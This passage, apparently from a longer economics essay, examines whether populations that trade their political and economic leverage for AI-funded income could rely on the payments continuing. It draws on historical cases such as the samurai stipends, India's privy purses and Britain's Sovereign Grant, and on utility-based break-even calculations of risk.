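Even a payer that intends to keep its promise is worse off if people cannot trust it, because they may resist a bargain that would have made everyone richer. The payer therefore has its own reason to look for a way to bind itself, and that reason is strongest before the exchange, while the population can still refuse.

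### What AI takes away from the recipients

In chapter 19 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argued that a monarch's riches and strength come from those of the subjects, so no king is secure if his people are too poor or weak to fight their enemies. This dependence protects the subjects even if the king is neither kind nor honest. Advanced AI threatens that protection because it could supply the king's riches and strength without the subjects.

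Workers who lost their jobs would most clearly lose the power to strike. Trammell and Ho set out the common argument that democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution partly because employers needed skilled workers, and literacy and crowded cities made it easier for those workers to organise. They could threaten to halt production if the government refused them representation.

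Taxes give people leverage too, as Drago and Laine argue. *Position* compares a future government that taxes AI with today's oil states, which can fund themselves without much help from their citizens and so have less reason to attend to them. The comparison concerns incentives and does not settle how such governments will behave, since some oil states treat their citizens generously.

Rulers have also needed people to fight for them. Soldiers and police officers have relatives among the public, and regimes have fallen when their forces refused to fire on a crowd. A robot would refuse only if somebody had designed it to. Carvalho warns that elites who no longer depended on the population would also have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education.

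As a group, the owners of AI would not need customers who have nothing to offer them, though a popular reply is that someone would have to buy what the machines made. An owner who gives people money to spend on the owner's goods ends up with the same money and fewer goods. The owner could instead use the machines to make whatever the owner wanted, or trade with other owners. Individual companies that sell to the public would still suffer if spending collapsed, and they might lobby for transfers.

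These kinds of leverage may not disappear at the same time. AI might replace office workers years before it replaces soldiers, electricians or the engineers who maintain the data centres. As long as the payer depends on some of these people, they can refuse to cooperate, although the payer may be able to buy their loyalty separately and leave everyone else with nothing. In the two-period game, whether the transfers continue depends on who still has leverage when the payer decides, so people's power when they accept the offer is a misleading guide.

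AI could also help solve the commitment problem. If engineers could build systems that ran the economy and kept making the payments no matter who gave the orders, the payer could bind itself, which Acemoglu's rulers cannot do. The payer would have to be unable to alter, replace or switch off the systems, and the recipients would need to be able to verify this before giving up their power. The systems would then hold much of the power, so everyone would depend on how they were designed.

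### Whether transfers would continue anyway

The condition C ≥ T applies to a payer who cares about nobody else. Real governments act partly from sympathy, habit and a sense of duty, and they may also pay because the sum is trivial to them. The dispute over whether transfers would last is largely about how much of today's redistribution depends on such motives and how much on the recipients' power.

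Barnett and colleagues expect transfers to continue, based on the past century. In developed countries, public spending on pensions, health care, disability, unemployment, families and housing has grown from less than 10% of national income in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35% in the twenty-first. Much of this money goes to people who would find work hardest and whose work would be least useful to others. A richer society could easily do more. They calculate that if full automation raised American output and tax revenue tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year on average.

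They also doubt that rich people could prevent redistribution. They argue that campaign spending has only small effects on how people vote, and that if wealthy people could coordinate to end redistribution, they would have abolished progressive income tax long ago.

However, the recipients could vote, as pensioners can. Social spending grew in the same century that most developed countries gave the vote to women and to the working men who still lacked it, so the rich may have failed to stop redistribution because everyone else had enough power to insist on it. The trend therefore fits both theories, and would favour Barnett and colleagues only if spending had grown as fast where the recipients had no political influence.

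The comparison with retired people is also imperfect because the workers who pay for pensions expect to draw them one day, and many would otherwise have to support their own parents. The owner of an AI company will never need a basic income and may have no friends or relatives who do.

Children are a harder case for sceptics, because they receive support even though they cannot vote. Barnett and colleagues describe how machines made families rich enough in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to stop sending their children to work, after which governments built schools and outlawed most child labour. People sometimes use new wealth to support those who have no power to demand it. But children have parents who love them and can vote, strike and protest on their behalf. The recipients in the exchange would have nobody in power who cared about them in this way, unless AI's owners felt strongly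 about their fellow citizens.

Qatar may be the closest present-day parallel. According to Barnett and colleagues, migrants make up about 94% of its workforce, so the economy depends little on its citizens' labour. The emir holds most political power, yet citizens can retire at 50 with a minimum pension worth more than $5,700 a month. Migrants, without whom the economy would stop, are not eligible for most welfare benefits. Qatar is good evidence against the theory that governments look after people only because they need their labour.

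Qatar's generosity to its citizens is weaker evidence that people without any power would be safe. Qatar has few citizens relative to its gas wealth, and the ruling family relies on them to run the state and accept its authority. The same government is much less generous to migrants, who are far easier to deport and to whom it feels no special obligation. Rich democracies also favor their own citizens, giving well under 1% of national income in foreign aid although the recipients are far poorer than pensioners at home. Transfers from the owners of AI could depend heavily on whether they see the rest of humanity as fellow citizens or as foreigners.

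Trammell and Ho explain how payments could last even if the recipients had no leverage. Rich people pay tax today partly because other rich people fund a legal system that would punish them for cheating. Each of them supports this system because the others do. The same mutual enforcement could keep money flowing to people who produce nothing, and Trammell and Ho say that no law of nature rules this out. In the game, C would then come from other powerful people instead of the recipients.

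This arrangement is vulnerable because the people who enforce it would save money by ending it. A single owner who stops paying faces punishment, but if all the owners agree to stop, nobody is left to punish them. Trammell and Ho accept that a shock or a new agreement among the wealthy could disrupt the arrangement, and they understand why people want a stronger guarantee.

Carvalho argues that governments built welfare states because they feared that the upheaval of industrialisation would lead to socialist revolution. If that were the only reason for transfers, they should shrink once machines can suppress a revolt. But Carvalho also notes that welfare obligations kept expanding, to a level he considers largely unsustainable. Fear of revolution cannot easily explain why they grew in decades when revolution was unlikely. Voters' demands are a better explanation, and institutions that people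 have come to regard as normal are also hard to remove.

There is good evidence that transfers can survive when recipients do not work, and some evidence that they can survive when recipients have little say in government. Large transfers to people who have neither labour to withhold nor political influence are much rarer, and the examples usually involve sympathetic relatives or a ruler who still needs the recipients' loyalty. Payment under the offer is therefore uncertain, and there is no basis for a precise probability.

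### Three groups that took an income in place of power

In a few historical cases, a group explicitly gave up power in return for a promised income. The samurai of Japan, the princes of India and the British Crown are well known partly because their stories are dramatic, and someone could pick other examples to argue that such promises hold or that they fail. Three chosen cases therefore cannot show how often payers default. In each of them, a small privileged group also gave way to a state that ruled a whole country, whereas in the exchange of power for AI-funded wealth, a whole population would give way to a few. Small groups are cheaper to pay and have less power in numbers. The cases are more useful for understanding why a payer continued or stopped.

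**Japan.** The samurai were hereditary warriors who had ruled Japan for centuries and lived on stipends from their local lords. In 1868, lower-ranking samurai led a revolution that created a central government under the Meiji emperor. Three years later, the new government abolished the lords' domains. Yamada (2021), in *Making reform and stability compatible with each other*, reports that the government let the lords keep their private wealth and gave them pensions and noble titles. It had assembled an army in case they resisted, but all of them accepted. Many lords were glad to give up their domains, because more than three-quarters of the domains had debts larger than a year's revenue.

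The government also took over the stipends of about 400,000 samurai households, which came to more than 30% of its spending. Reductions had already begun. *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (2)* describes one group of retainers whose stipends had fallen by up to 97% by January 1870, leaving them with an average of 15 koku of rice each (a koku is about 180 litres), a lower-class living standard at the time. In December 1873, according to the Digital Archives' *Sample of Government Certificate for the Stipend (25Yen)*, the government offered samurai with stipends of less than 100 koku a grant, half in cash and half in certificates, if they gave up their stipends voluntarily.

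Only about a third of those eligible accepted the early offers, as Basco and Tang, in *The Samurai Bond*, note. In 1876 the government stopped asking. It converted all the remaining stipends into its own bonds, worth 173.9 million yen in total. To set the size of each bond, it multiplied the annual stipend by a factor that was lower for richer samurai, who also received a lower rate of interest:

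| Old stipend (yen a year) | Bond as a multiple of the stipend | Interest | Share of old income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25 | 14 | 7% | 98% |
| 100 to 150 | 11 | 6% | 66% |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 7.5 | 5% | 37.5% |
| 70,000 or more | 5 | 5% | 25% |

The government's annual bill fell from 34.6 million yen before the revolution to 12.8 million. The poorest samurai lost almost nothing in nominal terms, but Yamada finds that the interest was too little for most households to live on, and high inflation soon reduced its value. Stipends had also been hereditary, whereas the government could end the interest by repaying the bonds.

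By then the samurai had lost much of their ability to object. The government had created a conscript army in 1873, and in 1876 it banned them from carrying swords. Carvalho cites them as people whom technology made dispensable, since the best swordsmen in the world were no match for conscripted peasants with rifles and artillery. Four major revolts broke out within a year, and the government defeated them all. The last was the Satsuma Rebellion of 1877, which more than 30,000 former samurai joined.

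The farming landlords fared better. They paid much of the government's revenue and could have supported the rebels. In 1877 the government cut the tax on their land. It made concessions to a group it needed while defeating one it could do without during the same crisis, as the two-period game would predict.

Yet they honoured the bonds, repaying the last of the 7% bonds in 1891 and the last of the 5% bonds in 1906. One likely reason is that the bonds had become useful to the state. A law of 1876 let new banks use them as capital, and Basco and Tang report that the number of national banks rose from 6 to 153 in three years, with samurai supplying about three-quarters of the money. Defaulting would have damaged these banks and the government's credit, whereas stopping a stipend hurt mainly its recipient. People who rely on transfers may therefore be safer if they hold claims that the payer's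 economy depends on, although inflation can still erode a claim fixed in money.

The samurai could also still earn a living from their skills. They were better educated than most Japanese, and former samurai at first held nearly 80% of government jobs. Others became teachers or, with government loans, started businesses. Yamada cites an estimate that more than half of samurai households eventually found an income through the state or commerce, and some of the old elite regained influence as local politicians in the 1890s. Many other households fell into poverty. If AI did nearly all work better than people, a household whose transfers stopped could not recover by finding work or starting a business, as many samurai did.

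**India.** The princes obtained a much stronger promise. When British rule ended in 1947, more than 500 of them governed states within the borders of the new India. Over the next few years they merged their states into it, and in return the government promised many of them tax-free annual payments, known as privy purses, totaling about 58 million rupees a year. Article 291 of the 1950 constitution guaranteed the payments and charged them directly to central government funds. Vallabhbhai Patel, the minister who had negotiated with the princes, told the assembly drafting the constitution that the payments were made in exchange for the princes' surrender and that failing to make them would be a breach of faith.

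The princes gave up their territory and armies but kept palaces, private fortunes and titles. They could also vote and stand for election, and several won seats in parliament, but they didn't have enough votes to block a change to the constitution. In 1970 the government of Indira Gandhi proposed an amendment to end the purses. It passed the lower house but narrowly failed in the upper one. The president then withdrew recognition from all the princes by decree, which would have had the same effect, but the Supreme Court struck the decree down that December. Gandhi called an early election, won a two-thirds majority in the lower house, and before the end of 1971 had the constitution amended to cancel the purses and every obligation to pay them.

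The guarantee had some force, since an independent court enforced it against the government and the princes received their money for about two decades. But it depended on political support. By 1971 stopping the payments was popular with an electorate in which many people were desperately poor, so C was probably below zero, meaning that Gandhi stood to gain by breaking the promise even apart from the money saved. The payments were tiny compared with the national budget, but that did not protect them.

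Many Indians thought abolition was just. They saw no reason for taxpayers to keep enriching people whose ancestors had been kings. Recipients of AI wealth could face a similar complaint. After a few generations, neither they nor the people in charge would remember the bargain, and payments that began as compensation for giving up power might look like an inherited privilege.

**Britain.** The Crown's bargain has lasted much longer. When George III became king in 1760, he surrendered the Crown's hereditary revenues, including income from its lands, and Parliament granted him £800,000 a year to cover his household and some costs of government. He kept a great deal of power, since he could choose ministers, dissolve Parliament and reward supporters with offices and pensions. Parliament paid his debts when he overspent, and in 1777 it raised the annual sum to £900,000.

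His successors lost nearly all of that power, but the payments continued. Each new monarch has renewed the surrender of the revenues, and Parliament has changed the terms several times. Since 2012 it has paid a Sovereign Grant, which is calculated from the profits of the Crown's former revenue-producing lands and was £86.3 million in 2024–25. The payments have lasted partly because the monarch still does a public job, and the grant pays for staff, travel and palaces.

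Parliament could abolish the grant by passing an ordinary law. The monarch has no practical means of stopping it, so the income depends on what politicians and voters want. For most of the period since the Crown lost its power, the monarchy has been popular enough that a government that cut off the grant would have lost support among voters, who could remove it from office. People who accepted the offer would have to rely on their rulers' goodwill, because nobody could remove rulers who stopped the transfers.

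## Whether the powerful would share because sharing costs them little

Diminishing marginal utility applies to rulers as well as their subjects. If a household gains little from its second million dollars a year, the owner of a fleet of AI companies presumably gains even less from another billion. Giving that billion away would then barely hurt the owner, who would also have little reason to seize more. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander suggests that the world may become so rich that a tiny amount of redistribution and private charity would let even the poor "live like kings".

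This reply is awkward for people who refuse the offer because extra consumption is worth so little. If they also expect the payer to keep every dollar, they have to explain why the payer's wants differ from everyone else's.

How much a payer would mind sharing depends on γ, the curvature of the payer's own utility function. The table shows how much utility a payer loses by giving away 10% of a fortune, measured in multiples of an average person's consumption today.

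| Payer's fortune | γ = 0 (constant returns) | γ = 1 (log utility) | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.105 | 0.0011 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.105 | 0.000011 |

With constant returns, giving away a tenth of a fortune reduces the payer's utility by a tenth. Under log utility the loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.105, whatever the starting fortune, so a trillionaire would mind giving away a tenth exactly as much as a schoolteacher would. The loss from giving a fixed percentage shrinks as the payer grows richer only if γ is above 1, which is also the condition for utility to have a ceiling. Anyone who calls the offer worthless because of that ceiling must therefore accept that a rich enough payer with the same γ could make it and lose almost no utility.

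For a payer with log utility, giving away a fixed sum reduces utility less when the payer's fortune is larger, because the sum is a smaller share of it. If the payer owns 1,000 times what all households consume today, giving those households ten times their present consumption takes 1% of the fortune and lowers the payer's utility by about 0.01.

### Drexler's Paretotopia

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), the engineer Eric Drexler applies this reasoning to conflict, asking what happens to a struggle over resources when everyone can see that the total is about to grow a thousandfold. The growth would come from AI that can perform any service people want, which Drexler calls "comprehensive AI services" in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). An outcome is Pareto-preferred if it makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off, and Drexler uses "Paretotopia" for a range of futures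 in which every party gains a great deal.

Suppose that A and B each hold half of the world's resources and have log utility. The table shows how much each would gain or lose, compared with today, under two ways of dividing the new total.

| Division of the new total | Total grows by 50% | Total grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Half each | A +0.41, B +0.41 | A +6.9, B +6.9 |
| 90% to A | A +0.99, B −1.20 | A +7.5, B +5.3 |

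When the total grows by only half, A's greed leaves B much poorer than before. When it grows a thousandfold, B ends up 200 times richer even with the small share. Most of A's gain then comes from the growth, so A has less reason to fight over the split.

But under log utility, A gains the same 0.59 by taking 90% instead of half, however much the total grows. In a footnote to *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), the article version of the talk, Drexler concedes that log utility values every doubling equally, but answers that most people judge the choice from their current position. Someone who receives $100,000 a year would be eager to double it, but would care much less whether a windfall came to $100 million or $200 million. This is plausible, and it means that γ is above 1 for changes on this scale.

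The danger of a fight gives A a better reason for restraint, which holds even under log utility. Suppose a failed attempt to take 90% would leave A with only what it has today. If the total grows by half, A should make the attempt when the chance of failure is below 59%. If the total grows a thousandfold, A should do so only when that chance is below 8%, because A would be risking a utility gain of 6.9 for an extra 0.59. Drexler likewise concludes that trying to grab everything has a negative expected payoff once the risk is counted.

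However, this calculation only works if B can make the attempt fail. If A is certain to succeed, A does better by taking 90%, however much the total grows. A population that has accepted the offer is in B's position but lacks B's means of resistance. The argument is a good case for countries or companies to agree on a division while each can still hurt the others. Drexler wants diplomats to have draft agreements ready before the growth arrives. The argument gives much less assurance to people who have already given up their power.

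Drexler does not claim that abundance settles questions of power. In his talk, he treats oppression as a harder problem than poverty, since people object to others' wealth partly because the wealthy tend to use it at other people's expense. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* lists several things that would reduce conflict, including information that everyone can use at once, but says that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic".

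### Values that modest resources can satisfy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a value resource-satiable if a modest amount of resources can satisfy it almost completely. The desire for a long, healthy life among friends is resource-satiable, but the desire for as many happy beings as possible to exist is not, because the millionth star's worth of energy could support as many of them as the first. If total resources are enormous, people with these two kinds of values can both get nearly everything they want.

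Drexler considers an energy supply of 10^26 watts, on the scale of the solar system, physically realistic. If eight billion people each had a million watts, about 100 times what an average American uses now, together they would use less than a ten-billionth of that supply. Even a ruler who valued every watt equally would give up almost nothing by making them all comfortable. The reply therefore doesn't depend on the ruler having diminishing returns, as long as the economy grows that large.

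It does depend on the payer wanting to pay. Suppose a payer with log utility cares about everyone else's wellbeing a times as much as about the payer's own, and treats everyone else as a single household. A payer who gives away a share s of all wealth chooses s to maximise

ln(1 − s) + a ln s,

which gives s = a/(1 + a). With a at 0.01, the payer gives away about 1%. In an economy that produced 1,000 times what households consume today, this would be enough to raise their consumption about tenfold. With a at zero the payer gives nothing, however small the cost, and a payer who enjoys other people's suffering might spend money to cause it.

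So even a little goodwill could help others a great deal. Most people have some, so at least a few of the very rich would probably want to help. But the people who end up in control won't be a random sample. Anyone too scrupulous to seize power may lose to someone who isn't, and if the owners have mixed motives, some of the population could end up depending on the least generous of them. Goodwill also has boundaries, as the small foreign aid budgets of rich democracies show.

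Owners might also make one another give, through the kind of mutual enforcement that the economists Trammell and Ho describe. Trammell and Ho call this a "philanthropic equilibrium" when no law requires the transfers, and they know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

Some of a ruler's aims might never be fully satisfied. Rank is one, although a ruler can share generously and still keep it. In Drexler's example, billionaires stay on top and build starships while the world's poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. Rivalry among the billionaires is more of a problem, because each may want a little more than the others have. A ruler devoted to a religion or an ideology might feed everyone lavishly and still forbid them to live in ways it condemns, since being rich does not make heresy easier to tolerate. And a ruler who wants to fill space with a particular kind of civilisation may give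 people comfortable lives on Earth but no say in what happens anywhere else. These rulers could pursue their aims without leaving anyone poor, but they would still want power for purposes that consumption cannot serve.

### Promises made before the windfall

Goodwill is more useful if those who would later share their wealth make a binding commitment early. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggested that AI companies adopt a "windfall clause", under which shareholders would keep profits up to some very high level, such as a trillion dollars a year, and the rest would go to humanity as a whole. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues developed the idea in a 2020 report, *The Windfall Clause*, which proposes that companies bind themselves in advance to donate a substantial part of any extraordinarily large profits.

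The case for pledging to share future profits is that the pledge costs a company little when it signs. Suppose a company promises half of any profits above 1% of world output. No company earns that much today, so signing costs nothing. If the company later earned 5% of world output, it would owe 2% and keep 3%, and its shareholders would still be richer than any in history. Before anyone knows which company will win, each has some reason to want the winner bound by a pledge. Signing may also earn a company the trust of its staff and of governments.

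OpenAI made a similar commitment in 2019, when it set up a company whose first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Profits beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised and removed the caps. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company's shares and a right to more if their value rose steeply.

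The foundation may do better under the new terms if OpenAI is merely very successful, because it owns a large stake from the start instead of waiting for investors to reach their caps. But the caps were meant for the case in which AI produced almost unimaginable profits. The foundation would then have received nearly all the profits above the caps, and its shares now entitle it to a much smaller part. Investors had little reason to fight over the caps while such profits seemed remote, and far more once they seemed possible. A company that signs a pledge when it has almost nothing to give up finds the pledge easy to make, and for the same reason the pledge is weak evidence of what the company will do later.

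OpenAI was also still subject to outside control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the reorganisation, and they obtained conditions before letting it proceed. The commitment problem returns if a company becomes too powerful for courts and governments to control, because it could then change its terms without anyone's permission.

### What a satisfied ruler still wants

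A ruler who has everything money can buy may still fear losing it. With γ = 2 and ū = 7, consuming 1,000 times today's average gives a utility of 6.999, and consuming 500 times gives 6.998. Losing half of that consumption would lower the ruler's utility by only 0.001, whereas death would lower it by 6.999. Even a ruler who considered only the coming year would give up half of their consumption to lower the chance of being killed by 1 in 7,000.

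A ruler so rich that more consumption would barely benefit them gives up little by sharing, but they also give up little by spending on guards, surveillance and weapons. A moderately rich ruler might hesitate to spend half of their fortune on a small improvement in safety, but a ruler this rich has few better uses for the money. This is a serious weakness in the claim that seizing more becomes pointless, because the ruler may want more for protection rather than consumption.

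Rival rulers can drive up each other's spending on arms. In a standard economic model of a contest, each of two rivals wins with a probability equal to its share of their combined arms spending. If both care only about expected wealth, each spends a quarter of the prize's value, so together they spend half. That fraction stays the same however large the prize is. The remaining half could still pay for everyone's comfort many times over, but frightened rulers may be reluctant to spend it that way.

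In a security dilemma, each side builds arms to protect itself, and the other mistakes them for preparations to attack. Drexler suggests that both sides could stop racing if they built weapons that plainly could only defend. The 2024 *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* goes further, arguing that one party's much greater resources need not endanger another, though it leaves the details for later work. In the newsletter *AI Prospects*, Drexler argued in 2025 that uncertainty about AI's military uses is a reason to seek security through cooperation instead of trying to win an arms race. These proposals might restrain rival states, which can build their own defences, but an unarmed population would need someone else to build its defences and then not interfere with them.

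A frightened ruler may also take away the population's remaining leverage. A ruler who would give up half a fortune for a tiny gain in safety is unlikely to keep free elections or independent courts out of kindness alone. Generosity might reduce the ruler's fear, since people who live well have less to gain from a revolt, but paying people and taking away their leverage is safer for the ruler than doing only one.

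### Whether rich factions would stop seeking control

In online debates about AI and democracy, some people argue that abundance would make coups less tempting. A faction that seizes power in a poor country may escape poverty, but the members of a faction in a very rich country already have most of what they want for themselves and would risk losing it all in a failed coup. Their example is Norway, which did not become noticeably more authoritarian when it grew rich from oil. They expect that if oil income rose to 95% of the economy, Norway would remain a democracy and share enough for its poorest tenth to live better than the richest tenth of any large Western country does today.

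Norway has a real record of combining fossil fuel extraction with a strong social democracy, and Ifri's *Norway's Energy Policy Dilemmas and Debates* (2026) describes a country that has long prided itself on this. Critics reply that Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo are more typical of states that live off their natural resources. Optimists who cite Norway answer that neither was a rich democracy when the money arrived. They have a point, because Norway's institutions already worked and could control the new income from the start. But they accept that this leaves them with a single case, in which oil has never come close to supplying 95% of the economy.

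A more important difference from the offer is that Norwegians kept their votes and most of their economy still runs on their work, so a faction that tried to seize the oil money would have faced voters, unions and an army of ordinary Norwegians. Norway shows that people with power can share a windfall without losing their democracy, but it is little evidence of how people would fare if they gave up that power in return for the windfall.

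The critics also argue that factions may fight for reasons that more wealth would not remove. Once a ruler no longer has to fear strikes or revolts, groups divided by religion or identity may see control of the state as a matter of survival, and each may strike first because it expects the others to. The critics further doubt that kindness would last when it conflicts with self-interest. Europeans who had long objected to enslaving fellow Christians found religious reasons for enslaving Africans when colonies needed labour. This history warns how easily people justify what benefits them, but it is a less exact forecast of how owners of capable AI would behave, because slaveholders wanted their victims' work and these owners would have no use for it. They would be more likely to neglect people than to exploit them, and sharing that costs the owners little is better suited to preventing neglect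 than exploitation.

The low cost of sharing makes destitution less likely if the people in control have some goodwill and AI makes them so rich that keeping everyone comfortable costs them almost nothing. It gives much less protection to rights and physical safety. A ruler could keep every household at ten times its present consumption and still imprison anyone who organised an opposition. Extra money matters less to a ruler that rich, so paying people is a small sacrifice, but letting them vote the ruler out would be as great a sacrifice as before.

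## The largest risk of loss that a transfer can justify

However cheap sharing is, the payments might still stop, so a household needs to know how large a risk of loss a given transfer justifies. Jones similarly asked how large a risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth from AI.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Jones circulated the model in 2023 and published it in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). It starts from how much people value being alive compared with having more to spend. Jones writes the value of a year of life as

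v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c),

where u′(c) is marginal utility. Dividing by marginal utility turns wellbeing into money, and dividing by c turns the money into years of consumption. For an average American today, v is about 6. It rises as people grow richer, because each dollar they spend on staying alive costs them less wellbeing. At γ = 1, consumption has to rise 55-fold to lift v from 6 to 10. At γ = 2, a rise of 57% is enough.

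In the simplest version of the model, society chooses how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year adds 10% to consumption and brings a 1% chance of killing everyone. Another year is worth the risk as long as 1% of v is less than 10%, so society should stop once v reaches 10. With log utility, that takes 40 years, and the total chance of extinction is one in three. At γ = 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when the total chance is 4%. If the yearly risk were 2%, society should stop once v reached 5. Since v is already 6, society should never start, even with log utility.

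In the fuller version, society decides once whether to adopt the AI. If it does, everyone may die immediately, but if they survive, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. People face a 1% yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes, and the future counts for another 1% less each year. The table shows the largest probability of extinction that Jones found worth accepting.

| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once |
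|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 93% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

At γ = 2 or 3, infinite consumption is worth little more than 10% growth because utility has a ceiling and fast growth soon brings people close to it. At γ = 1, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing. In a talk at the San Francisco Fed, *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), he said that he would never take a one-in-three chance of killing everyone, and concluded that his utility is not logarithmic. But someone whose wellbeing does rise with the logarithm of income could also refuse that gamble because they think the end of humanity is worse than eight billion separate deaths.

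### A break-even rule for the exchange

Jones did not apply the model to a trade of power for wealth. The rule below adapts it to that choice, and neither the rule nor the figures that follow from it are Jones's. It uses five quantities:

- p is the probability of loss if people accept the exchange.
- q is the probability of loss if they refuse and keep their power.
- u₀ is their yearly utility if they refuse and suffer no loss.
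- u₁ is their yearly utility if they accept and the transfers continue.
- L is their yearly utility after a loss.

People who accept can expect (1 − p)u₁ + pL, and people who refuse can expect (1 − q)u₀ + qL. Accepting is at least as good when

p ≤ 1 − (1 − q)(u₀ − L)/(u₁ − L).

The right-hand side is the break-even risk. The rule assumes that loss is permanent and immediate, and that power has no value for its own sake.

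If loss means death, L is 0, and if people who keep their power are safe, q is 0. The rule then simplifies to p ≤ 1 − u₀/u₁. Jones's value of life gives u₀ = 6 for any γ. Under log utility, a hundredfold rise in consumption lifts utility from 6 to 10.6, so the break-even risk is 1 − 6/10.6, or 43%. The table repeats the calculation for other transfers and includes the γ of 1.26 that Layard and colleagues estimated from happiness surveys.

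| Consumption multiplied by | γ = 1 | γ = 1.26 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% | 22% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| 100 | 43% | 31% | 14.2% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 35% | 14.3% | 7.7% |
| Any amount, however large | no ceiling | below 39% | below 14.3% | below 7.7% |

At γ = 2, a tenfold rise in consumption justifies a 13.0% risk of death, and unlimited wealth justifies 14.3%. Raising the offer above tenfold could therefore change the decision only for someone who estimates the risk at between 13.0% and 14.3%. Under log utility, the required rise in consumption soon becomes implausibly large, reaching about 66 million-fold for a 75% risk of death.

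The happiness surveys' estimate of γ = 1.26 weakens the case for refusing a transfer, because at that value a tenfold rise in consumption would justify a one-in-five chance of death. At γ = 2, no transfer would justify that risk. Most financially comfortable people would probably turn down the trade, which suggests that the happiness estimate is too low for choices of this kind, or that the formula doesn't capture how people weigh death.

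The ceiling on risk is also higher for someone who values life less. For γ above 1, it equals 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v), with v measured at today's consumption. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones compares the $10 million value of a life with a newer figure for average consumption, $56,000 a year, which makes an average American's remaining life worth about 180 years of consumption. Over 40 remaining years, that puts v at 4.5 instead of 6, which raises the ceiling from 14.3% to 18% at γ = 2 and from 7.7% to 10% at γ = 3.

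A hundredfold rise for everyone may also be more than AI can supply for some time. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) simulates an economy in which machines improve at every task as quickly as computers have. In the simulation, income per person rises over the next few decades to between 1.5 and 23.5 times what it would have been on the old trend. A 23.5-fold rise would justify a 34% risk of death at γ = 1 and 13.8% at γ = 2.

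The curvature of utility hardly affects the break-even risk when gains are small. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes an illustrative calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour and total output rises by 19%. If everyone's consumption rose by 19%, the break-even risk of death would be 2.8% at γ = 1 and 2.6% at γ = 2.

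### How bad the loss would be

People who stop receiving transfers may not die. The next table keeps q at 0 and varies what happens to them.

| What people are left with after a loss | γ = 1, hundredfold rise | γ = 2, unlimited wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Today's consumption | any risk | any risk |
| Half of today's consumption | 87% | 50% |
| A tenth of today's consumption | 67% | 10% |
| Death | 43% | 14.3% |
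| A life as bad as today's is good | 28% | 7.7% |

If the worst outcome is today's standard of living, people should accept the transfer at any odds, judging by consumption alone. If their consumption could fall to half of today's level, then at γ = 2 they could lose one unit of utility or gain almost one, so they should accept a risk of loss of up to roughly 50%.

The break-even risk for falling to a tenth of today's consumption at γ = 2 is lower than the one for death only because the formula assigns such poverty a lower value than death. Anyone who would rather be poor than dead should put the break-even risk for poverty above 14.3%.

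L can also be an average over several outcomes. Suppose that people whose transfers stopped would have a 90% chance of returning to today's consumption and a 10% chance of dying. L would then be 5.4, and unlimited wealth would justify a 62.5% risk of loss at γ = 2. The payer's likely conduct after breaking the promise therefore matters as much as the chance of a broken promise. If a payer could cheaply keep everyone at today's standard, and would do so out of slight goodwill or fear of revolt, a high p is much easier to accept. People who cite the 14.3% ceiling need evidence that loss would mean something close to death, not just that a payer would cut the transfers.

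Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, count gradual disempowerment as a possible existential risk alongside extinction. The break-even rule has to treat the two separately. People who lose all their influence but remain safe and keep receiving every payment have not suffered a loss as the rule defines it. If they would still mind, they object to losing the power itself, and u₁ is too high because it doesn't account for that objection.

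### What refusal would leave people with

Keeping power doesn't guarantee safety. If people who refuse the exchange already face a 10% risk of death from losing their protection later, the γ = 2 ceiling rises from 14.3% to 22.9%, but the risk that the exchange can add falls from 14.3 to 12.9 percentage points. With a 50% baseline risk, the ceiling is 57.1%, and the exchange can add only 7.1 points. The allowable added risk shrinks because the transfers benefit people only if they survive, and fewer would survive even without the exchange.

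The case for accepting is strongest when accepting would lower the risk below the baseline. A population that expected AI to strip it of power within a decade, whatever it decided, might do better to sell some of that power now for claims the payer would find hard to cancel. If p is then no higher than q, any transfer makes the exchange worthwhile. L Rudolf L's advice to use leverage while it lasts rests on a similar comparison.

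People who refuse the transfer may also become richer than they are today, which would lower the risk that the transfer can justify. Jones's formula for infinite consumption without longer lives starts from the same 14.3% ceiling at γ = 2 but halves it to 7.1%, because consumption would still grow by 2% a year without AI and eventually bring much of the benefit. At γ = 3, the ceiling falls from 7.7% to 2.6%. If people who kept their power could expect ten times today's consumption from their own share of AI's output, u₀ at γ = 2 would be 6.9, and unlimited wealth would justify only a 1.4% risk of death. The transfer should therefore be compared with what people could get without giving up power, since comparing it with today's incomes makes it look better than it is.

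On the other hand, stopping AI altogether might require a large sacrifice. In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), a household can veto AI development by permanently giving up a fraction of its consumption. If AI succeeds, total consumption rises by a factor of 1 + η, but the household may keep only a fraction φ of its former share. When φ(1 + η) is below 1, the household ends up poorer. For instance, if total consumption grew tenfold, a household that kept less than a tenth of its old share would be poorer. Because the household cannot insure against this danger, a veto can be rational even if the household does not fear technology.

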